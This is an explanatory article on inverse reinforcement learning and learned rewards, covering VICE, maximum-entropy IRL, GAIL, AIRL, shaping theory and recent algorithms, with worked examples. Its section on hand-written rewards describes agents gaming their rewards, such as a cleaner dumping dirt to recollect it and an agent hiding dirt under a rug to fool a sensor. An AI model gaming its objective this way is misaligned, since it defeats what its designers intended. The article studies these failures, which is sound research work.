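# Defining rewards from data: variational inverse control with events and inverse reinforcement learning

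## Rewards and three ways to supply them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. A reward function sets the reward by giving a number to each state of the world, or to each pair of state and action. Most of the theory takes this function as given, but in practice somebody has to supply it, and a small mistake in it can produce behaviour that nobody wanted.

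Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from demonstrations, which are full records of an expert performing the task. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method called VICE that needs less from the expert. It uses success examples, which are single states or images that show the finished task but not how it was reached. In both methods, the expert is the person or system that defines the task through the data. A third approach starts from a reward that a person wrote by hand and treats it as evidence of what that person wanted.

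### A robot, a book and a shelf

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm to put a book into an empty slot between other books on a shelf. This task has all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem.

The state $s_t$ is the information available to the agent at time step $t$. Here it is only an 84 by 84 pixel colour image from the robot's camera, without the angles of the arm's joints. The action $a_t$ is a motion of the gripper. The dynamics are the probabilities $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ of each possible next state. Here they describe how the image changes when the gripper moves, and whether the book slides in or catches on its neighbour. The robot does not know these probabilities and can only sample from them by moving. The policy $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly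 at random with set probabilities. Singh and colleagues varied the arm's starting position and left more than one slot open, so no single fixed motion would be enough. The learned policy usually put the book in the nearest slot.

Suppose now that the reward function $r$ gives 1 at every step in which the book stands in a slot and 0 at every other step. The return is the sum of these rewards over one attempt, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

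$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one. With $\gamma=0$, only the present step counts, so a reward for reaching a shelf many steps later has no effect on how a robot arm moves now. In the standard formulation, given in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), the agent seeks a policy with the highest expected return, where the expectation averages over chance in the dynamics and in the policy's choices.

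Late rewards make learning hard. If the reward stays at 0 until the book is in place, an arm that has never put it there has nothing to learn from, and even after a success it is unclear which earlier motions contributed. A common remedy is reward shaping, which changes the reward at intermediate steps to speed up learning, for example by adding a little for each centimetre the book moves towards the slot. Ideally, this doesn't change which policy is best.

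### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

VICE, and the form of IRL that it extends, both use a variant of this objective. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning the agent maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its policy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its choices:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\,r(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, and the second term in the brackets is the entropy bonus. An action the policy chooses with certainty adds nothing, since $\log 1=0$. An action it chooses half the time adds $\log 2$, about 0.69. So if the left slot and the right slot earn equal reward, a policy that picks each half the time scores 0.69 more than one that always picks the left.

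In maximum entropy reinforcement learning, the difference in reward between two actions determines the ratio of their probabilities. In a single choice, an action whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and one whose reward is higher by 5 is about 148 times as likely. The same rule holds over many steps, except that a measure of future reward and entropy replaces the immediate reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't fix this ratio, so the best action can get all the probability however small its lead, leaving none for the second best or the worst.

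The ratio lets a method infer rewards from behaviour. If an expert faces that single choice repeatedly and picks the left slot three times as often as the right, then under the model the left slot's reward is about 1.1 higher. The model also allows for an imperfect expert, because it gives an occasional clumsy motion a low probability rather than zero. The scale of the reward matters under the maximum-entropy objective. Doubling every reward makes the policy less random, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it leaves the best policy unchanged.

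Some forms of IRL don't use the maximum-entropy objective. Gammelli and colleagues also describe maximum-margin methods, which look for a reward under which the expert outperforms other policies by a clear margin. Singh and colleagues chose maximum entropy partly because, they say, algorithms of this kind tend to give stable and robust policies on real robots.

### Why hand-written rewards fail

The usual example of a bad reward is one that measures a vacuum cleaner's success by the amount of dirt it cleans up. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warned that a clever agent with this reward will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of a later edition, the machine cleans up the dirt, dumps it on the floor and cleans it up again. In a room with one kilogram of dirt, a cleaner that stops once the floor is clean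 collects one kilogram, while one that empties its bag onto the floor nine times and starts over collects ten. An agent that learns to dump dirt has learned correctly, because dumping is the better policy under that reward.

The chapter's remedy is to give one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity use and noise. It generally advises basing rewards on the results one wants in the environment rather than on how one thinks the agent should behave. This still leaves some choices open, since a cleaner that does a mediocre job all day can reach the same average cleanliness as one that works hard between long breaks.

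The larger difficulty is measuring how clean the floor is, which Russell and Norvig pointed out is harder than weighing dirt. A robot rewarded for not seeing any mess might close its eyes, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) puts it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a similar problem in a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt, a disposal bin and a sensor that counts the cells that do not read as dirty. The agent can carry dirt to the bin or put a rug over it, and the sensor reading rises either way. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-coded policy that only covers dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor without disposing of any, while a policy that disposed of 3.6 patches on average scored 23.9. An agent that learned from the sensor's reward, plus some shaping to guide it around the grid, reached 23 and delivered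 no dirt to the bin. That last result comes from one agent on one layout, in a world Osei designed to have a gap between the sensor reading and actual cleaning, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often real designers make this mistake.

For a robot with only a camera, the trouble starts earlier, because the obvious formula cannot be computed. In one of their simulated tasks, Fu and colleagues had a robot arm push a block to a goal, and as a yardstick they wrote a shaped reward by hand:

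$$-0.2\,\lVert x_{\text{block}}-x_{\text{arm}}\rVert-\lVert x_{\text{block}}-x_{\text{goal}}\rVert$$

The first term rewards moving the arm toward the block, and the second rewards moving the block toward the goal. The block's position, $x_{\text{block}}$, is available in a simulator but usually not to a real robot. The book robot receives about 21,000 colour values per image, but not the book's position. Getting that position requires a vision system that finds books or extra sensors in the scene. Singh and colleagues cite earlier projects that used thermal cameras to track fluids, motion capture to track objects and an accelerometer to read the state of a door. Each new task needs its own equipment, although much of the appeal of learning directly from images was that it would avoid the need to build such equipment.

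A reward based on what the robot can already measure may not capture the task. For another task, draping a cloth over a box, Singh and colleagues set the reward to the negative distance between the gripper and a target position. The gripper went straight to the target and the cloth did not cover the box. That robot also had no camera input, so the comparison changes both the reward and the input. But a camera alone would probably not have helped, because going straight to the target was already the best path under that reward.

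### Three sources of reward for the book task

A person who wants a robot to put books on a shelf can record demonstrations. They guide the arm by hand or steer it by remote control, and save every image and gripper motion from start to finish. They must be able to do the task by controlling the robot, which Singh and colleagues describe as slow and unintuitive for most people.

IRL uses the recordings to infer a reward function under which those motions would be good ones. Behaviour cloning, by contrast, copies the motions directly. Gammelli and colleagues explain the difference with a driver crossing a city. Behaviour cloning learns to turn right at a particular junction, but has nothing to copy at a junction the driver never visited. IRL might learn that the driver prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which helps on any route. In the book example, IRL has to separate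 the goal (the book upright in a slot) from habits of the person's hand, and the recordings do not label which is which. Many different reward functions can fit the same demonstrations, a problem known as reward ambiguity.

Providing photographs of shelved books takes much less effort than giving demonstrations. Fu and colleagues explain that the photographs show *what* the outcome is, while a demonstration shows *how* to reach it, so the person need not know how to move the arm. For the book task, Singh and colleagues supplied 80 success images with the book in different slots, because several arrangements satisfy the goal and no single picture captures it. During about three hours of practice, the robot then presented 75 more images, and a person answered yes or no to each.

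The learner must work out which shared features of the photographs make them successes and which, such as the lighting, are accidental. VICE does this by estimating the probability of an event, a yes-or-no variable that records whether the desired outcome holds at each time step. The reward is the logarithm of that probability, so it is 0 when success is certain and about −4.6 when the probability of success is one in a hundred. The learner must also discover the route to the shelf by trial and error, because the photographs show none of it. If the person would mind the arm knocking over a vase on the way, the learner may not be able to tell that from pictures of a neatly shelved book.

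The remaining option is a designed reward, which a person or program writes explicitly as a formula, code or test. For the book, it might be the negative distance to the nearest open slot, with a penalty for pushing hard against the shelf. The person must decide which quantities matter and how to weight them, and must provide instruments to measure them. Ordinary reinforcement learning then optimizes the formula as written and only has to find a policy. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) has the learner also infer what the designer intended, based on the formula and the situations in which the designer expected it to apply. A designer who had only a roomy shelf in mind may have written nothing about crushing the neighbouring books. On a crowded shelf, this learner would be uncertain whether crushing them was acceptable, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would proceed as if it were.

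Accurate data can still mislead. The demonstrator may swing the arm wide to avoid a lamp that will not be there tomorrow, and the photographer may happen to use only the left slot. Choosing between these sources therefore means asking what each algorithm requires of the person's data for the recovered reward to match what they wanted. The reward matches if an agent trained on it does what the person wanted, including from starting positions and on shelves that appear nowhere in the data. Its numerical values can differ from those of the intended reward, since adding the same constant at every step of a fixed-length attempt leaves the best policy unchanged.

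## How a reward is learned from demonstrations

IRL methods differ mostly in how they choose among the many rewards that fit the same demonstrations.

### Rewards under which the expert is optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which rewards make a given policy optimal. In the simplest case the learner knows the dynamics and the expert's whole policy, and the reward depends only on the state. Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the value of state $s$, meaning the expected return from there on if the agent follows $\pi$. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, the expert's action leads on average to states at least as valuable as those that any other action $a$ leads to:

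$$\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')$$

The reward of the current state does not appear in the condition, because the agent collects it whichever action it takes. Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive the condition from the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into its immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows.

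The values are linear in the rewards, so each inequality is a linear constraint on the rewards. A world with 100 states and 4 actions gives 300 constraints on 100 unknown rewards, and the solutions form a whole region. That region always includes setting every reward to zero, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell described the full set of solutions and derived three algorithms for picking one from it. Two of the algorithms need the expert's entire policy as input, which is much more than recordings of a few attempts supply.

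### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to imitate the expert without identifying the true reward. They had in mind tasks such as driving, where a person cares about several things at once and would struggle to specify the trade-offs. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s)=w\cdot x(s)$. For a driver, $x(s)$ might include whether the car is in the right-hand lane and how close the next car is. The return of a policy $\pi$ is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the policy's feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that it collects on average.

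A policy whose feature expectations equal the expert's earns the same return as the expert, whatever the weights are. If the feature expectations match only approximately, with absolute differences that sum to at most $\epsilon$, and no weight is larger than 1 in size, then the two returns differ by at most $\epsilon$ (McGill University course slides, 2024). For example, if there are two features and the policy's expectation for each is within 0.05 of the expert's, the returns differ by at most 0.1.

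Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy to do best under those weights, and repeats until the margin is small. They showed that it ends after a few rounds with a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, even though it may never find the expert's reward. That is enough for copying a driver on familiar roads, but the guarantee applies only when the learner and expert act in the same environment, so it may not hold once the roads change.

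### Maximum-entropy IRL

Feature matching leaves a choice open as well, because many policies can have the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled it by choosing, from all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's features, the one with the highest entropy. This distribution shows no preference between trajectories beyond what the features require. When the dynamics are deterministic it has the form

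$$P(\tau\mid w)=\frac{e^{\,w\cdot x_\tau}}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\tau'}e^{\,w\cdot x_{\tau'}}$$

where $x_\tau$ adds up the features along trajectory $\tau$. This is the rule from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, applied to whole trajectories.

The learner then picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. Let $L(w)$ be the average log-probability of a demonstration. Its gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, is the expert's average feature counts minus the model's:

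$$\nabla L(w)=\bar{x}_{\text{expert}}-\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid w)\,x_\tau$$

If the expert uses a feature more than the model predicts, the feature's weight in the reward goes up. At the best fit, the expert's feature counts equal the model's, so Ziebart and colleagues' method keeps Abbeel and Ng's guarantee.

Suppose a driver has three routes to work. The motorway has features (1, 0), the river road has (0, 1), and the back streets have (0, 0). Over ten days the driver takes them 6, 3 and 1 times, so the driver's average feature counts are (0.6, 0.3). With both weights at zero, the model gives each route a probability of one third, so its expected feature counts are (0.333, 0.333). The first gradient is the driver's counts minus the model's, or (0.267, −0.033). A step of that size raises the motorway's weight and slightly lowers the river road's.

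After this step the model's probabilities are 0.399, 0.296 and 0.306. The next gradient is (0.201, 0.004), so the river road's weight starts to rise. It fell at first only because the model's starting probability for that road, one third, was slightly higher than the demonstrated 0.3. The weights converge when the model's probabilities match the demonstrated 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The back streets always contribute $e^0=1$, so the other two exponentials must be 6 and 3, and the weights are $\ln 6=1.79$ and $\ln 3=1.10$. The average log-probability of a demonstration rises from −1.10 to −0.90.

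If the expert always took a best route, they would use all three only if the routes were equally good, so both weights would be zero. With the probabilistic model, we can infer an order of preference from the same ten days. This requires a separate assumption that real people depart from the best choice in the way the model describes.

The learner can list every trajectory when there are only three routes, but the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues therefore compute the model's feature counts from state visits. A backward pass from the end of the trip sums the exponentiated rewards of the paths that continue from each state and converts these sums into action probabilities. A forward pass uses these probabilities to compute the expected visits to each state, beginning at the start of the trip. The learner repeats both passes for every gradient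 step. With deterministic dynamics, the likelihood has no local maxima below the global one, so the steps lead to the best fit.

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, which covered more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, described by 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. After learning from a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their start and destination. On average, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a planner that picks the fastest route and 75.3% for a maximum-margin method. The closest competitor, which modelled each turn separately, reached 77.7%. Training and test trips came from the same drivers on the same network, so the results don't show how well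 the learned weights would predict routes on different roads.

When the dynamics are random, Ziebart and colleagues' tractable formula multiplies a trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of its random outcomes. This is an approximation, which they justify by assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour, and it favours gambles. Suppose one road gives a certain reward of 1 and another gives 2 or 0 with equal chance. The formula gives the gamble a weight of $(e^2+e^0)/2\approx4.2$ and the certain road $e^1\approx2.7$, so the gamble comes out about 1.5 times as likely even though both roads have the same average reward. Maximum *causal* entropy IRL, a later formulation, makes the probability of an action depend on its expected future reward and entropy, so the two roads are equally likely. The adversarial methods build on this version.

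### Training a discriminator against the policy

The taxi study had a map, a list of features and a way to work out the model's behaviour exactly. A robot with a camera has none of these. Adversarial methods use a neural network instead of the features, and samples from a policy that is still in training instead of exact state visits. They repeat four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
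2. Train a discriminator, a classifier that tells the expert's data from the current policy's.
3. Compute a reward from the discriminator, higher where the data look more like the expert's.
4. Improve the policy a little on that reward.

The scheme resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, produces images and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) showed in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that a sample-based form of maximum-entropy IRL is mathematically equivalent to a GAN whose discriminator receives, as an extra input, the probability that the generator assigns to each sample.

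*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses an ordinary discriminator without that input. Its method, GAIL, aims only to learn a policy, since Ho and Ermon questioned why a learner should recover a reward if the purpose is to act like the expert. They started from a proof about occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted. If the reward can be any function, and nothing penalises complicated ones, then running IRL and training on the resulting reward gives a policy with the same occupancy measure as the expert. GAIL seeks that match directly. Apart from an optional entropy term, it minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are equal.

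Let $D$ be the discriminator's probability that a choice came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round.) In the commuting example, suppose the policy still picks each route a third of the time. With equal amounts of data from the expert and the policy, the best possible discriminator has $D = 0.6/(0.6+0.333) = 0.64$ for the motorway, 0.47 for the river road and 0.23 for the back streets. GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is 1.03, 0.64 and 0.26 respectively, which pushes the policy towards the motorway. Once the policy reaches the expert's proportions, $D$ is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for every route, so a new agent trained on this final reward would not learn which route to prefer.

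GAIL did well as an imitation method. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, with experts they had trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while behaviour cloning never passed 60%. Cloning needed less expert data than GAIL on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target. GAIL needed few demonstrations, but it took about as many practice steps as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

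### Keeping the reward with AIRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward would survive the training. Their method, AIRL, computes

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The network learns only $f$, because the policy's probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ is known and can be put directly into the discriminator's formula. The policy is trained to maximize $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The first term is the learned reward, and the second is the entropy bonus of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. VICE later uses the same form of discriminator with success examples.

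AIRL's discriminator also ends at 0.5 everywhere if training succeeds, but here 0.5 means $e^{f}=\pi$, so $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's probability. For the three routes, $f$ is −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. Compared with the back streets, $f$ is 1.79 higher for the motorway and 1.10 higher for the river road, and these differences are the weights that maximum-entropy IRL found.

The earlier proposal by Finn and colleagues, GAN-GCL, compares whole trajectories. It gave a poor learning signal in the AIRL experiments because a discriminator over trajectories easily overfits. Comparing single steps instead fixed this but created another problem. When a task has many steps, the final $f(s,a)$ is the advantage of each action, which is its value relative to the value of the current state. The advantage is a valid reward in the original environment, but because it includes everything the action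 leads to under the training dynamics, it encodes the expert's route as well as the expert's goal.

### Shaping and reward ambiguity

Fu, Luo and Levine trace the problem to a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The added terms do not change the best policy. Over a whole attempt, they cancel in pairs and leave only the discounted potential of the last state minus the potential of the first. If the last state has zero potential, every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount. By the same theorem, no other change to the reward has this property for all possible dynamics. This is useful for designing shaping bonuses, but for IRL it means that optimal demonstrations in one environment are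 not enough to distinguish $r$ from any of its shaped versions, unless the method restricts the form of the reward.

Suppose a corridor has three positions, A, B and C, and a robot earns 1 on entering C, with $\gamma=0.9$. If $\Phi(B)=1$ and $\Phi=0$ elsewhere, the step from A to B now earns $0+0.9\times1-0=0.9$, and the step from B to C earns $1+0.9\times0-1=0$. The return from A was $0+0.9\times1=0.9$ and is still $0.9+0.9\times0=0.9$. The robot also gains nothing by moving from A to B and back, because the step back earns $-1$, which is discounted to $-0.9$ and cancels the 0.9 from the first step.

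Storing these numbers as rewards for actions causes a problem when the dynamics change. Pressing right at A always led to B, so a reward of 0.9 for pressing right at A fits the data perfectly. If somebody then builds a wall between A and B, with a longer way round to C, pressing right leaves the robot at A but still gives it 0.9 each time. A robot that pushes against the wall forever gets a return of $0.9/(1-0.9)=9$. The shaping formula would give it no reward for this, since a robot that starts and ends at A gets $0.9\times0-0=0$. The stored reward fails because it depends on the original dynamics, which the wall changed.

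### Separating the goal from the shaping

AIRL's remedy is to build the shaping term into the discriminator and throw it away afterwards. It replaces $f$ by

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma\,h(s')-h(s)$$

where $g$ and $h$ are separate learned functions. The function $g$ sees only the state, so it has no way to store a payment for pressing right. The function $h$ can absorb the values that the discriminator needs in order to judge single actions. After training, the designer keeps $g$ as the reward.

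In the corridor, the agent receives a reward of 1 for being in C, after which the attempt ends. Without the entropy bonus, the values of A, B and C are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The advantage of pressing right at A is $0+0.9\times0.9-0.81=0$, and the advantage of standing still there is $0.9\times0.81-0.81=-0.081$. A reward that stores these advantages by action is still higher for pressing right when the wall is up. In the split version, $h$ holds the three values and $g$ gives a reward only at C, so an agent that trains on $g$ has a reason to find the way round the wall.

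The proof that $g$ equals the true reward, up to a constant, requires that the dynamics be deterministic, that the true reward depend only on the state, and that training reach the optimal $f$. It also requires a condition that Fu, Luo and Levine call decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can reach both of them in one step, and every state must connect to every other through a chain of these links. A corridor in which the robot can only move right fails this condition because each position has only one successor. If the robot can also stand still, it can reach both its current position and the next one in one step, so neighbouring positions are linked and the condition holds. The links allow the proof to separate the terms that depend on $s$ from those that depend on $s'$.

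Each condition can fail in an ordinary task. If a person cares about the robot's energy use or how gently it pushes, their reward depends on actions, and $g(s)$ cannot express it. The constant is harmless when attempts have a fixed length, but it matters when they can end early. Suppose training returns $g=r+1$ in the corridor. Walking to C is then worth about 3.5, but standing at A forever is worth 10, so the robot stays at A.

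A companion theorem shows the converse, that a reward must depend only on the state if it leads to the right policy under *all* possible dynamics. The proof uses a small world in which one action leads to a good place and another to a bad place. A reward for taking the first action works until the two actions swap their effects, and then it leads the agent to the bad place every time. Requiring a reward to work under all dynamics is strict, though. A reward that depends on actions may still work under the changes that somebody actually expects, such as a heavier book or a more slippery shelf.

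### The transfer experiments of 2017

Fu, Luo and Levine first checked the theory on small random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, where any action taken in one particular state gave a reward of 1. State-only AIRL recovered this reward, while a version whose reward also depended on the action recovered a shaped advantage. When they trained again under newly drawn dynamics, the state-only reward led to optimal behaviour, and the other did only marginally better than random actions.

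They then moved the wall in a simulated maze, so an agent that had learned to pass it on one side had to pass it on the other. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. GAIL's trained policy, copied into the new maze, scored −29.9. GAN-GCL scored −40.2 with a state-action reward and −41.8 with a state-only reward. The action-dependent rewards led the agent along the old path, which the wall now blocked.

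In another test the agent's body changed. A simulated four-legged ant learned to run forwards, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled its two front legs. State-only AIRL produced a new gait in which the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, while GAIL's copied policy scored −58.8 and the two forms of GAN-GCL scored −44.8 and −43.4. The learned reward carried over well enough to produce forward motion, but the score was only about 41% of the 315.5 achieved by training on the true reward.

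The gap between AIRL and GAIL comes partly from retraining, because AIRL's agent was trained in the new environment while GAIL's policy stayed fixed. This difference fairly reflects what the methods produce, since GAIL yields only a policy and AIRL yields a reward that can be used for retraining. GAN-GCL also included retraining, but it failed even with a state-only reward, which Fu, Luo and Levine attribute to its poor learning on the original tasks.

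Without any change of environment, the advantage over GAIL disappears. These are the average scores over five runs with 50 demonstrations each, where higher is better:

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, states only | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
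| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

Restricting the reward to states makes transfer possible, but on the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, the state-only version scored less than half as much as the version that also used actions. A designer who expects the robot to stay in one environment may therefore prefer the unrestricted reward.

To be reusable, a reward must also guide an agent that is just starting to learn. During adversarial training, the discriminator only has to separate the expert from the *current* policy, and it can lose the ability to detect the flaws of earlier ones. A reward from the end of training may then give a new agent no useful direction. Fu, Luo and Levine reduced the problem by also training the discriminator on data from the policy's previous 20 iterations. All their demonstrations came from experts they had trained on the true reward, and these demonstrations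 fit the maximum-entropy model far better than those of a person steering a robot arm would.

### What transfer needs from the data

Restricting the reward to states is one way to remove the ambiguity, and demonstrations in more than one environment can also reduce it. If a second environment has a wall at A and the expert takes the long way round, a reward of 0.9 for pressing right at A no longer fits. A candidate reward must make the expert's behaviour optimal under both sets of dynamics, and a shaping term learned under one set will usually fail to do so under the other. The new environment only helps if it changes what the expert does. If the new wall stands where the expert would never have gone, the demonstrations stay the same and rule out no further rewards.

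Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, make a related distinction between newer methods that learn rewards implicitly and those that learn them explicitly. Implicit-reward methods such as IQ-Learn learn only a function that gives the total future value of each action, then derive a reward from it. This saves computation, but the value depends on the dynamics of the training environment, so the reward becomes inaccurate when those dynamics change. Explicit-reward methods learn the reward as a separate function, which the designer can restrict to depend only on states. If the function also depends on actions, it can still contain a shaping term, as the unrestricted form of AIRL did.

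The theorems about exact recovery don't account for approximation error. A neural network's reward is reliable, at best, near states that appeared in training, and a new environment may lead the agent to other states. The proof also compares perfect optima, so it doesn't bound how much worse the agent may perform with a slightly wrong $g$ after the dynamics change. Measuring the difference between two rewards, rather than two policies, is a separate problem.

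### IRL algorithms in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial methods became common in robotics and animation, often in a form that departs from IRL's original purpose. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025) surveys this work. In Adversarial Motion Priors (2021), the discriminator takes short clips of motion as input and needs no record of the expert's actions. Later related methods typically use clips of two to eight frames. The discriminator's output can serve as a reward for natural movement, alongside a hand-written reward for the task. A person then still has to define the goal, because the demonstrations define only the style of movement.

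Li and colleagues describe two recurrent failures. Early in training, the policy's motions are so unlike the expert's that the discriminator separates them perfectly, and its output barely changes when the policy improves slightly. The policy may also settle on a few motions that fool the discriminator and drop the expert's other motions. Engineers have tried different loss functions and learned summaries of motion that encourage the policy to vary its motions. Some have gone back to explicit rewards that measure the distance to a reference motion. These are easier to interpret and control, but they keep the robot so close to the reference that it has trouble deviating when the task requires it.

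Other researchers have dropped the adversarial game and returned to maximum likelihood. Chen and colleagues show that several recent methods, explicitly or implicitly, maximise the probability of the expert's behaviour under the policy that the reward induces. The gradient generalises the one from 2008. For a reward $r_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, it is the average of $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ over the expert's data minus the average over the model's. With a linear reward, these averages are the feature counts again. A typical method in this family alternates one round of policy improvement with one gradient step on the reward, so it never solves a full reinforcement learning problem between reward updates.

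The PIRO algorithm also limits how far the reward may move in each update. Small enough updates provably never lower the likelihood if the actions are finite, the reward is bounded and the learner finds the exact best policy each time. The step size in the proof is too small to be practical, so PIRO uses a larger, adjustable limit and an approximate policy, which the proof does not cover.

With a single expert trajectory on a newer version of the ant task, PIRO scored 5,967, against 5,926 for the expert, 997 for GAIL and 991 for AIRL. On the humanoid, PIRO scored 5,955, the expert 5,501 and GAIL 508. GAIL did slightly better than PIRO on a one-legged hopper, 3,536 to 3,362. PIRO's developers reported these figures and gave every method the same training budget. GAIL's humanoid score is far from the expert-level imitation that Ho and Ermon reported in 2016 with other settings, so the performance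 of an adversarial method evidently depends heavily on tuning and the amount of practice. None of the methods yet matches the expert on harder tasks. With ten demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, PIRO scored 254 and the expert 1,063.

The same work offers much less evidence on transfer. In a 7 by 7 grid, PIRO recovered a state-only reward close to the true one. Chen and colleagues also trained a reward on a simulated moon lander and reused it after adding wind. The new policy generally landed, with some failures, but they didn't compare it with any other method. So progress since AIRL is clearer in stability and imitation than in transfer, which AIRL was meant to provide.

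*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses potential-based shaping to guard against errors in a learned reward. Its system, FLORA, learns from as few as five video demonstrations. It tracks points on the gripper and the objects, and a language model writes a short program that estimates progress from their relative positions. A numerical search then tunes the program's constants. FLORA uses the tuned program as a potential $\Phi$ and adds the shaping term to a separate reward that is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. If the program misjudges progress, learning may be slower, but by the shaping theorem the best policy stays the same. On a real robot arm, the same learned function worked with new object positions, camera angles and objects without further training.

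The theorem covers only the shaping term that Xu and colleagues add, though they say that shaping rules out reward hacking by construction. An arm that can trigger the success signal without finishing the task would still learn to do so, and the five demonstrations are not used to define that signal. On long tasks, shaping can also fail to reward partial progress. The intermediate terms cancel, so an arm that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment earns nearly the same reward as one that never touches it. FLORA adds milestones that preserve the credit for the lift even if the arm later drops the object.

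## What demonstrations assume about the expert

Recordings show what an expert did, so any method that infers a reward from them needs a rule for how the expert turns rewards into actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this rule a behavioural model and note that most IRL algorithms use one of three. In Ng and Russell's model, the expert always takes an optimal action. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes better actions more often. The maximum-causal-entropy expert, which AIRL assumes, also chooses partly at random, but accounts for the randomness of its later choices when planning.

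The standard methods also assume that the expert has a single reward function throughout the recordings and knows the dynamics that the learner uses in its calculations. Ordinary people break both assumptions. A driver who has not heard that the motorway has reopened takes the river road, and a learner that assumes the driver knows will infer that the driver dislikes motorways. A person who shelves books neatly in the morning and hurriedly in the afternoon has two reward functions, and the learner fits a compromise that describes neither.

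Researchers have built versions of IRL that account for particular failings, such as short-sighted planning, false beliefs and mistaken models of the dynamics. But Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) point out in *Supervised Reward Inference* that real people show all of these failings at once, along with many that nobody has modelled.

### The Boltzmann model with the wrong settings

In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action depends on $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards:

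$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

The number $\beta$ describes how reliably the expert picks the better action. At $\beta=0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of the best action approaches 1.

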